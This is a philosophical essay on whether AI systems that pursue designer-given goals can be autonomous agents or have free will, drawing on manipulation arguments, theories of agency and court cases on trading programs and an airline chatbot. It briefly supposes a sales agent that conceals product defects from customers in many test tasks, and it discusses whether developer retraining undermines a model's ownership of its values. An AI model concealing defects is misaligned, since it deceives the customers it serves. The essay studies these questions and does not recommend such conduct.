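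Anyone who thinks that people govern themselves and machines do not will have trouble using the two arguments to support the argument from origin. Each relies on the premise that a designed person does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. Someone who accepts that premise cannot say both that Ernie lacks self-governance because Diana designed him and that his undesigned twin has it.

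Kearns turns this into a dilemma. If the manipulation makes Ernie unfree, the argument does not apply to ordinary people, who were not manipulated. If it does not, the manipulation is not essential to the argument. A critic of machine autonomy could accept the first alternative and say that design undermines a machine's autonomy in the same way. But the judgment that Ernie is unfree may not be widely shared, since Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, concludes that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases do not support Mele's argument.

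A further case comes from a survey by De Marco and Cyr (2024), *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Natalie is a gentle woman until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values while she sleeps. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour. Nobody gave her these new values, yet they seem no more her own than if a team of scientists had installed them. If so, having no designer is not enough to make a goal one's own.

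Paru, another gentle woman, does have manipulators, who give her a killer's values. But her decision is undetermined. Until the last moment she might kill her neighbour Peter, kill his twin brother, or fall unconscious, and she kills Peter. If she is not responsible, then an undetermined choice does not make up for the way she acquired the values behind it. The purchasing agent would be in a similar position if its random numbers came from radioactive decay, because the company would still have supplied the standards it uses to compare A and B.

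### Present structure

Some compatibilists reject the second premise of the argument from origin. Frankfurt, who explains self-governance in terms of what a person endorses, holds that how autonomous a choice is does not depend on where the conditions behind it came from. On his view, Ernie can govern himself, and so could a machine with the right structure of desires.

Another of Mele's stories raises a problem for this. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires brainwashers, who erase her competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves working all day and, on reflection, approves of her life as fully as Ann does. On Frankfurt's view, Beth is as autonomous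 as Ann. Mele says that she is not, and it is hard to disagree.

Michael McKenna makes Frankfurt's position easier to accept by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. An open-minded person who starts with Case 4 does not know whether Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases do not relevantly differ, she should be equally unsure about Case 1. McKenna also points to real people who change deeply without foreseeing or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report. A new father's devotion to his daughter seems to be his own. But he normally keeps many of his old values and can use them to assess the new one, whereas Beth's brainwashers removed whatever she might have used to object.

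In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer argues more narrowly that even if a couple conceive a child with a specific plan for what he will do at thirty, their plan has no bearing on whether he is responsible when he does it. This is convincing for ordinary parents, partly because their plans have so little influence, whereas Diana's plan succeeds completely. A defender of Fischer can answer that blind forces would have determined Ernie's life just as completely.

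De Marco and Cyr also report Fischer's later suggestion that intuitions about manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which he does not think responsibility requires. If he is right, someone could hold Ernie responsible and still doubt that he governs himself. Showing that manipulated people are responsible would then not refute the argument from origin.

### When history matters

The other main compatibilist reply is that an agent's history matters, but only some histories are a problem. On what De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views, cases like Beth's are a problem because the new values bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. She had used those capacities when she rejected the dean's arguments. The second premise would then apply only to goals installed by bypassing an agent's capacity to reflect.

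In this form the premise covers Beth but not Ernie, since he had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she made him. Similarly, a language model cannot assess reasons at the start of training, so its early training bypasses nothing. Later training may be different. If a model can already assess arguments about honesty, and its developer changes its attitude to honesty by adjusting its weights, the developer bypasses that ability instead of persuading the model. Retraining a capable model would then threaten its ownership of its goals more than its initial training did.

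John Christman's historical condition is, roughly, that a person's desire is her own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it, provided that the reflection is not itself the result of manipulation or some other distortion. She need not have actually reflected. A thirty-year-old violinist who learns how hard her parents pushed her might love playing as much as before, or might feel that the ambition was always theirs.

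Christman's proviso matters in Beth's case, because her new values might make her grateful to the brainwashers. But to apply it, we need a way to tell distorted reflection from sound reflection that does not depend on whether we like the result. The same problem arises for a model whose training includes favorable descriptions of that training.

Historical conditions can also be negative, requiring that something such as brainwashing did not happen, or positive, requiring that something did happen. Fischer (2021), in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history but favours a positive condition. The choice matters for a newly trained model, which might satisfy a negative condition because it had no capacities for training to bypass. To satisfy a positive condition, it would still have to do something to make its values its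 own.

### Engineered robots

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) apply Mele's view to machines. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, so their argument does not depend on which capacities robots currently lack. They argue that even this robot might not be autonomous, because engineers would have given it these capacities and the attitudes that go with them.

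They rely on Mele's notion of compulsion. A person is compelled to have a value if her psychology prevents her from doing anything that would enable her to get rid of it. If she did not arrange this compulsion herself, the value is not authentically hers. Mele extends the idea to agents who never had other values, such as one whom a devil creates with fixed values.

According to Hakli and Mäkelä, even a robot that learns from experience depends on an initial objective given by its designers, such as a reward function to maximise. Without one, it would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. That objective guides everything the robot learns, and the robot cannot get rid of it.

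Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a mercenary whose tyrannical father raised him to be a soldier. After two years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone can imagine a robot that got bored with its factory job and took up mathematics.

But the mercenary's change also started from something he did not choose. Bloodshed made him uncomfortable, and presumably he could not have decided to enjoy it. Similarly, a newborn with no drives would not learn anything. Hakli and Mäkelä reply to the comparison with genes and upbringing that the kind of determination matters, not determination as such. But they also say that compulsion does not require an agent who compels. If so, evolution could compel people to have their most basic drives, and it is no longer clear why engineering is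 the wrong kind of determination.

The claim about reward functions is also weaker for language models than for the robots it was originally about. A reward function is part of the program that trains a model. The finished model can run without it, and what the model pursues may differ from what the function rewarded. Whether the model can get rid of a value therefore depends on the model rather than the reward function. In ordinary use, a model cannot alter its own weights, which is a good reason to think it cannot get rid of its values. If it had the tools to retrain itself, whether it could do so would depend on whether its present values could ever lead it to use those tools.

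### Revising a final goal

A well-known argument, which Totschnig (2020) calls the finality argument in *Fully Autonomous AI*, suggests that goals given by designers could not be an agent's own. It holds that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal. Giving up that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to do so. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paper clips converts the entire universe into them. People do change their deepest aims, which defenders of the argument explain by saying that human minds are muddled and never had a single final goal.

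Totschnig objects that a goal is not separate from an agent's understanding of the world, partly because what the goal means depends on that understanding. The paper-clip machine would have to decide whether a bent wire is still a paper clip once there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Defining the goal in more precise terms only postpones the difficulty. The definition of a metre uses the terms light, vacuum and second, which depend on scientific theories that might be wrong. An agent with such a goal could end up like a modern chemist told to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in but that does not exist.

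Totschnig concludes that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for all practical purposes, determining the goal by itself, but this doesn't seem to follow. A courier who finds that a street has a new name must work out what his instructions mean, and the sender may be surprised at where the parcel ends up, but the courier has not chosen the destination. Similarly, a machine's goal does not become its own just because the developers can't predict how the machine will interpret it. A hidden random seed could also make the interpretation unpredictable without making the goal the machine's own.

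Totschnig's other objection is that the agent might not accept the goal. A machine with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. He thinks this holds on all the main theories of where values come from.

A defender of the finality argument can reply that understanding a standard is different from being motivated by it. The purchasing agent might explain very well why buying paper needs a justification and still place the next order as usual. Totschnig has to assume that a general intelligence would apply its understanding of justification to itself. The finality argument depends on an equally large assumption, that the machine has one final goal and judges everything by it. If a machine has several values of similar weight,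 as people do, it could use some to criticise others without working against its own aims.

Totschnig claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone can build one now. In 2020 he could say that artificial agents understood only a narrow domain, such as road traffic for a self-driving car. Language models can now discuss nearly every subject, including their own goals, which mostly removes that obstacle. But the fact that a particular system could revise its goals does not show that it has revised them, or that it has tested its original goals and decided to keep them.

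### Genes, parents and developers

Training resembles upbringing at the starting point, since neither a child nor a model chooses its first values, and each can assess a value only by using others it already has. If an unchosen starting point were enough to prevent self-governance, nobody would govern themselves. The second premise of the argument from origin therefore cannot be true of every installed goal.

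The comparison with evolution and parents is weaker on foresight. Evolution had no plan for anyone, and parents' plans often fail. Developers specify in detail the behaviour they want and test for it, although they foresee far less than Diana does. But foreseeing what someone will do is different from controlling it. A grandmother who knows a boy well may foresee that he will become a teacher, and his vocation is still as much his own.

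The developer's power to retrain a model is more important. Parents whose teenager rejects their religion can argue with her or punish her, but they cannot return her to the age of four and bring her up again. A developer who dislikes a model's conclusions can go back to an earlier copy and train it differently, as often as the budget allows.

A developer can also select among models. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so separate runs may produce models with somewhat different values. Suppose one run in ten produces a model that examines a certain rule and accepts it. If the developer trains 20 versions, the chance of getting at least one such model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The developer can release that one and delete the rest. Chance and the model's own reflection both contributed to the result, but the developer decided in advance which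 kind of model to keep.

Does this power matter if the developer never uses it? In Fischer and Ravizza's example, a learner driver guides her car even though her instructor could take over at any moment, so perhaps a model could likewise own a value that its developer leaves alone. Marina Oshana's view of the subservient wife suggests the opposite, that living under someone else's power can itself be incompatible with autonomy. This disagreement applies to people as much as to machines. The case is clearer when the developer uses the power, because a model whose developer removes each objection as it appears cannot really be said to have considered the matter.

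Latham and Tierney defend human responsibility with an argument that does not carry over to machines. They start from P. F. Strawson's idea that responsibility depends on our practices of praising and blaming one another. Excusing Plum because neuroscientists manipulated him would leave these practices as they are, but excusing everyone because determinism is true would destroy them, along with most human relationships. People could excuse every AI model because it has a developer and still treat each other as before. A Strawsonian would therefore need some further reason to count trained models as responsible.

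### Endorsement and conformity

Some developers now write down the values they want a model to have. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. If developers also write in such a document that they hope the model will regard these values as its own, training on it could teach the model to say that it does. That statement would be poor evidence that the model had accepted the values, because the model would probably make it either way.

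Suppose a developer trains a sales agent not to mislead customers, even if honesty loses a sale. A tester could check whether the agent's stated value is stable by asking about it in 100 different wordings, and whether it guides behaviour by setting 100 tasks in which the product has a hidden defect. If the agent defended honesty in 98 of the wordings but concealed the defect in 40 of the tasks, its stated value would be stable but would often fail to guide its behaviour.

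An agent that disclosed the defect every time might still just be conforming. A more informative test would use cases that the written rule handles badly. Suppose another rule forbids the agent to give out a customer's address, and a customer collapses during a call. An agent that follows only the wording would refuse to tell the ambulance service where she is. An agent that understood the reason for the rule would tell them, and might later suggest a better rule. The tester would have to ensure that no similar emergency appeared in the training examples.

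Endorsement should also respond to good arguments more than to bad ones. If the agent gave up its commitment to honesty after 60 per cent of strong objections and 55 per cent of feeble ones, it would probably be yielding to any pressure. If nothing anyone said ever changed its mind, the value would look like one of Mele's compelled attitudes, whereas a person who holds a value as her own can usually say what would make her reconsider it.

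Comparing two copies of a model could separate the effect of the values from the effect of the training. The developer would train one copy to be honest with customers and the other to put the sale first. The training documents would describe both values with equal approval and would not say whose values they are. If each copy defended whatever it had been taught, we would learn little beyond what was in the documents. If the second copy began to object to its rule because of what it had learned about trust and harm, while the first did not, that would be some evidence that the models were assessing their values. The developer would have to avoid further training in response to the objections during the experiment, since it might remove them without answering them.

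## Agency without self-governance

A system can pursue goals that are not its own. A site manager, for example, builds a house from an architect's drawings, with a client's money and by a date set in a contract. She had no say in whether the house would be built or how many bedrooms it would have. But when rain floods the trenches, she hires a pump, delays the concrete and brings the electricians in early. She is an agent, even though she is carrying out someone else's plan.

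The governance criterion is therefore wrong for agency, even if it works for autonomy. Definitions of AI agents often allow for agents that do not govern themselves. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable effect on its surroundings, keep some memory or context, and pursue goals, which may be "externally specified or internally generated". Ferreira counts acting within permissions as one kind of agent behaviour, including deliberately refraining from unauthorised actions.

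Taking goals from outside also makes AI agents useful. Chai and Railton point out that a user may be unable to specify every step in advance, especially under uncertainty, so it helps if she only has to supply the end goal.

Enough outside control can still remove agency. If the architect dictated the position of every brick by radio and the manager had to obey without thinking, the manager would contribute little more than physical labor. The fixed workflow in the table of governing powers is similar, because the company chose its action and plan beforehand. An agent must play some part in working out how to reach the goal, but it need not have chosen the goal.

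*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, treats agency and autonomy as separate design choices. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. In one example, an agent has low agency and high autonomy because it can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing many calculations unsupervised. Another agent has many tools but asks its user for feedback before continuing, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

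They use "autonomy" to mean operational independence, and neither agent in the example governs itself. The example shows that a developer can give a system more ways of pursuing a goal while supervising it more closely.

### List's test for free will

The philosopher Christian List thinks that an AI system could even have free will, and List (2025), *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for it. The system must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action. It must also have causal control, which means that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. None of these conditions concerns who set the goals, and List thinks it unrealistic to demand that an agent control everything that shaped its preferences.

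To apply the test, List draws on Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter could choose among several parties and picked one by comparing them in light of her preferences. List says that if we have good reason to explain an AI system in the same way, it has free will in a practically useful sense.

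A simple chess computer fails the test because, instead of saying that it chooses the best move, we could equally well describe it as a rule that takes each board position to the next. A thermostat fails for the same reason. List thinks we usually cannot explain people without talking about choice, and that the same may be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

The abstract of the 2024 version of List's paper set a higher standard, under which seeing the system as an agent had to be "explanatorily indispensable". The later abstract requires only good explanatory reasons. The difference could matter for the purchasing agent, because "It wanted to save money" explains many of its orders well, but an engineer could often explain them with the scores and the softmax rule instead.

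The condition of causal control is awkward for the view that random choice makes a system freer, because it requires the agent's intention to be the cause that makes the difference to the action. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention meets the condition because he would not have raised his arm without it, and would have raised it in other similar circumstances with the same intention.

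The purchasing agent's aim of keeping the stockroom full passes this test as a cause of buying paper, because the agent would order whenever paper ran low if it had this aim and would place no order otherwise. Its preference for supplier A fails the test as a cause of buying from A, because with the same preference it buys from B 27 per cent of the time. The agent therefore has more control over whether it buys paper than over which supplier it uses, and removing the random draw would increase its control over that choice.

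The draw may give the agent an intention to buy from A, and that intention may then control the order. But the agent's beliefs and goals still do not settle which intention it gets.

Sven Nyholm objects that people initiate, supervise and manage what AI systems do, so we should see the systems as collaborating with people rather than acting on their own. List replies that a system may have free will whenever it is making choices, even if it waits for a prompt, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant until spring. This answers the point about prompts but not the one about supervision. The example of the site manager is a better answer to that, since her client can inspect the work every day without managing the site.

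Another objection is that free will requires consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List, cites experiments by Shepherd (2015) in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed that the robots were conscious. List holds that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient, because his three conditions concern what an observer can explain from outside. The experiments are evidence about what people ordinarily mean by "free will". They give some reason to think that List has defined a weaker capacity, but they do not show that this capacity does not exist.

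### Alternatives in a deterministic machine

If a computer's complete state determines what it does next, it seems to have no alternatives. List answers that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it.

Suppose the purchasing agent sends its next order to A if a digit stored in its memory is 0 to 6, and to B if it is 7 to 9. If the digit is 4, a complete description of the machine allows only an order to A. A description of the agent's beliefs and goals omits the digit, so it allows either order. On List's view, both alternatives are real at the level of beliefs and goals, which is the level that matters for choice.

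The same is true of a coin and of the weather, however, and neither chooses anything. A coin's exact speed and spin may determine that it will land heads, but the description "someone tossed a fair coin" is compatible with either result. Likewise, today's pressure chart may be compatible with rain or sunshine tomorrow, even if the position of every molecule determines which will occur.

List can accept this, because both fail his first condition. Attributing desires to clouds, for example, does not help explain rain. But this means that the openness of the higher-level description does not by itself make anything free, because an outcome it leaves open is a choice only if there is an agent to make it.

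An incompatibilist will also object that leaving the digit out of a description does not give the machine a second path. List's best reply is that higher-level descriptions are more than a way of coping with ignorance. Even if we had a record of every voter's neural states, it would explain an election poorly. This is a good reason to believe that choices are part of how the world works. It less clearly supports the libertarian claim that more than one future is possible given every detail of the past.

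List's account of predictable choices raises a further difficulty. He dislikes alcohol and never orders it at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he maintains that he could choose otherwise. Any description of him as an agent includes his dislike of alcohol. If that dislike and the menu together determine what he orders, the description leaves only one outcome possible.

To say that the agent still has an alternative, List seems to need to define the word differently, as an option that an agent could take if it preferred to. He reads Martin Luther's "I can do no other" similarly. He thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values. On this definition, an agent that compares A and B has alternatives even if it always picks the one with the higher score, and explaining this requires neither a random draw nor a choice of level.

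Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, argues for compatibilist free will in language models and set the temperature to zero to remove random sampling. Porter gave the models moral dilemmas, added complications such as personal relationships or social pressure, and concluded that the models could revise their decisions for reasons. Zero temperature does not guarantee identical answers, as the experiment by Thinking Machines showed, but Porter's argument does not rely on any remaining variation. The evidence that the models responded to reasons is weaker, because a model that changes its verdict under social pressure may be weighing a new consideration or just yielding to the pressure.

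### Voyager and a fictional drone

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two cases. One is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. The other is Spitenik, an assassin drone that Martela invented. Aalto University, where Martela works, reports that he gave Spitenik the cognitive functions of present-day drones.

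Voyager can play a game for long periods without step-by-step instructions. According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, it experiments in the game and keeps refining a library of skills. Its language model both plans and executes, breaking a large objective into smaller tasks and revising its plan in response to what happens.

Martela argues that the only viable way to explain how Voyager and Spitenik behave is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this *functional* free will and distinguishes it from *physical* free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. He does not claim that either system has physical free will or is conscious.

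Calling a goal-based explanation of Voyager's behavior the "only viable" one may be too strong, since a programmer could trace each move to particular lines of code. But explaining why that code ran at that moment would probably require mentioning the task Voyager was working on, which is close to naming a goal. The goal-based explanation can also be tested. If Voyager is digging for iron because it needs a better pickaxe, it should stop digging when given one.

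Spitenik is a fictional drone, so it provides no experimental evidence, but it helps show what the test implies. A drone that chose its own route, hiding place and moment to strike could meet all three conditions for functional free will even if its operators had chosen the victim. Voyager comes closer to setting its own goals, because it decides what to try next. But its designers gave it the general aim of discovering as many different things as it could, and Martela's argument doesn't require it to be able to question that aim. Functional free will is therefore compatible with heteronomy, which means being governed by aims that others have set.

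### How a system comes to have goals

List and Martela rely mainly on how we can best explain a system's behaviour, while Patrick Butlin looks at how the system learned that behaviour. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action. In this theory, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action when the bird pecks because it has learned to respond to an internal state that indicates the pellets.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this theory is too broad. AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, learns to output "panda" when it is in an internal state associated with pictures of pandas, but it is not trying to achieve anything. Its output has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compares each output with the correct label.

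In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect the situations it meets later, and it learns to take advantage of this. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards.

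Suppose joining a supplier's discount scheme costs 1 and allows a cheap order worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects the whole error each time. After one attempt, its estimate is −1 for joining the scheme and 10 for the cheap order. The next time it joins, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − (−1) = 9, so the estimate for joining rises to 8. If an ordinary order is worth 3, the system will now join the scheme instead, accepting an immediate loss to make the cheap order possible.

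Butlin thinks reinforcement learners are agents in a minimal sense because they show what he calls instrumental behaviour. On his account, they can be agents even though designers chose their rewards. A trained system also does not have to choose at random to be an agent. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, selects the action with the highest estimated value.

Dennett asked why agency should require learning, when evolution or design could produce the same connections. Butlin admits that there is more to say in defence of the requirement. If an engineer copied DQN's final weights into a new computer, the copy would play just as well without having learned anything, and it would be odd to say that only the original was playing to win.

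Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that some of these systems act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead before acting. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, finds this too generous. Looking ahead shows that a system calculates the value of possible outcomes, but acting for reasons may also require it to recognise its reasons as reasons and to accept or reject them. Dung therefore separates the two abilities in a profile with five dimensions:

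| Dimension | What gives a system more of it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | seeking certain states despite disturbances, and calculating the value of outcomes |
| Autonomy | starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | affecting the world without anyone's help |
| Planning | making decisions that depend on each other over a long period |
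| Intentionality | having beliefs, and reflecting on its reasons |

A system may score high on one dimension and low on another, so we cannot always say which of two systems has more agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but may score high on every other dimension. A chatbot without tools does nothing until someone prompts it, and then only produces text, so it lacks both autonomy and efficacy in Dung's sense.

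Dung's profile also lets researchers test what kind of goal-directedness a system has. Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to prefer A because A includes free ink with every order, and the company then gets rid of the printers that use the ink. An agent that calculates the value of outcomes should lose its preference as soon as it learns about the printers, whereas one that has only learned that buying from A is good will keep buying from A until it learns from poor results. Psychologists run similar experiments on animals, reducing the value of a reward to see whether the animal still works for it.

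Dung's example of a robot that picks all its movements at random applies directly to the probabilistic criterion. The robot might start moving and affect its surroundings without anyone's help. But it would have no goals, and Dung holds that a system without goals is not an agent. The robot would have less agency than a bacterium, which avoids harmful substances.

The highest levels of the intentionality dimension are harder to separate from self-governance, because a system that could examine its reasons and reject some of them would have much of what Frankfurt and Watson require. Agency does not require self-governance, but the most sophisticated kinds of agency may involve some of it.

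### An information-processing condition

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its input without memory. A Class II system has internal states and may transform its input in complicated ways, but always by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are.

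Randomness does not raise a system's class. The formula for Class I is

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t)

where I(t) is the input at time *t*, R(t) is the output, α(t) is a factor that does not depend on the input, and ε(t) is a random error that averages zero. A loudspeaker that hisses gives a slightly different output each time it receives the same signal, but it stays in the lowest class.

The boundaries between the classes are less clear than the formulas suggest. Suppose the purchasing agent gives more weight to speed after a run of late deliveries. This looks like a change of rule, which would put the agent in Class III. But we could also treat the weight as part of the agent's memory, which it updates and applies by a fixed rule, and that would put the same program in Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would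 then no longer be an objective feature of a system. Yet their own classes seem to depend on what an observer counts as memory and what as a rule.

They also come close to making self-governance a criterion for agency. In their view, systems that follow purely external rules have less genuine agency than systems whose internal dynamics let them choose among several courses of action. They mention that agents with a built-in drive to explore as many different paths as possible can perform as well as reward-maximising agents while behaving more variedly.

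Exploring agents are a better case for variety than random choice is, since they seek variety rather than merely showing it. But "external rules" can mean either rules that dictate every output or goals set from outside. Rules that dictate every output reduce a system's agency because they leave it nothing to work out. A goal set from outside may still require a great deal of choice, as the site manager's does. A designer can install even the drive to explore.

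### Changing state without a stimulus

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) use "autonomy" for one of three criteria for agency. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They apply all three criteria at a *level of abstraction*, roughly the set of features an observer has chosen to describe.

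A random generator that produces a new number every second passes the test for autonomy because nothing outside has to prompt it, while one that produces a number only when another program requests it fails. An ordinary wall clock also passes, since it changes its state every second without being prompted, so passing does not depend on chance. Neither the generator nor the clock is an agent on the full account, because neither can change the rules it follows.

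Whether the purchasing agent is autonomous in this sense depends on the level of abstraction. In a description where a low-stock warning counts as a signal from outside, the agent only responds to stimuli. If the description also includes a timer inside the agent that makes it check the shelves every morning, the agent starts acting by itself. The company has the same authority over it in both cases.

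In a passage that List quotes, Floridi and Sanders write that artificial agents are "already free in the sense of being non-deterministic systems", which resembles the probabilistic criterion. List takes this to mean non-deterministic at the relevant level of description, which would not require physical chance. Floridi and Sanders also say that such agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently. They say the agents could have chosen differently because they are "interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive", and do not list random choice among these reasons.

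### Useful fictions

A sceptic can say that talk of goals and choices is only a convenient way of describing machines. Sailors may call the sea angry without believing it has feelings, and perhaps "the agent wants to save money" is no different. Keshet's claim that a model's states have meaning only for people leads to a similar conclusion.

Dennett replies that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system, and that there is no further fact for the sceptic to deny. Calling the sea angry predicts very little beyond the waves we can already see. But suppose two firms write purchasing agents in different programming languages. Knowing only what the agents are for, we can predict that both will switch to supplier B if supplier A triples its prices. If we studied the machine code of one agent instead, we may learn nothing about the other,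 and so miss what they have in common.

The sceptic can answer that fictions sometimes predict well too. Astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit by treating the planet as a point, although no planet is a point. Dennett has compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open. He thinks statements about both can still be true, because they describe real patterns in how things behave.

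For people who find even this too dependent on the observer, List suggests treating a successful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as what makes it one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. We could then be wrong about whether a system is an agent. If engineers found that a chatbot's apparently purposeful answers all came from a huge table of stored replies, we could conclude that it had never been pursuing anything. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly recommends considering a system's architecture along with its behaviour.

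On either view, an observer can predict an agent's behaviour from its goals without knowing who chose them. The client's neighbour can predict that the site manager will cover the timber before a storm, whether the manager is building the house for the client or for herself.

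## What the answer changes for responsibility and moral standing

Whether the purchasing agent is autonomous might affect who is responsible for its orders and what people owe the agent itself. Courts have already decided who is responsible for what programs do, and in one case the judges relied on the programs being deterministic.

### Quoine and B2C2

The case ended in 2020 with the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, and the number of offers on the exchange fell over the next six days.

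Quoine's system then calculated that two traders who had borrowed the currency ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The best offers left came from B2C2, a trading company whose program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

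Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin long before. His program needed a starting price to run, so he gave it one to use if the exchange ran out of offers.

Quoine argued that the two traders had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But programs on both sides made these trades, and no person knew about them until afterwards.

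The judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew. They called his program deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, and reasoned back from the output to the person who had programmed it. The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The appeal judges also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, because a programmer might discover a mistake later and let the program keep running to profit from it.

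The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions and had thought a trade at that price unlikely. They also held that the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

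One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The next morning, Boonen himself had emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and thought the law should not bind people to the results of such an obvious malfunction just because they had left the trading to computers.

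### Adding a random draw

Suppose Boonen's program had picked its emergency price at random between 8 and 12 bitcoin. Nobody could have worked out the exact price from the code, but Boonen would still have chosen the range, and the judges could have asked him why. If his reasons were the same, the judges should have reached the same result.

Random choice should not protect a dishonest trader either. A trader might program his system to make absurd offers at random, once in every hundred orders, hoping to catch other people's faulty programs. No one could predict when the next absurd offer would come, but he would have designed the system to exploit mistakes, and that would count against him under the majority's test.

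The Singapore Court of Appeal also described a deterministic program as one that cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. This differs from giving the same output for the same input. A neural network that has learned to set prices might always set the same price in the same conditions, although no programmer chose that price or could explain it. The coin-flipping thermostat's output varies, but it responds only as its programmer decided.

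The court's method is harder to apply to the neural network, because the network's programmer may have had no view about the price. Learning therefore limits the method, while a random draw makes little difference to it. The trial judge expected the law to develop further once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". Judges could still ask what the people running a learned program knew, because the majority included their knowledge as well as the programmer's. Mance's test would apply unchanged to either program.

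### Responsibility without a guilty mind

Many legal claims do not require proof that anyone knew of a mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had answered that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused to refund the difference.

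Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

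The airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal decided the case without knowing whether the chatbot chose its words at random. The tribunal did not need to know, because Moffatt's claim depended on whether the airline was careless and whether relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable and led to a loss. In *Quoine*, by contrast, the legal test required the judges to determine a person's state of mind.

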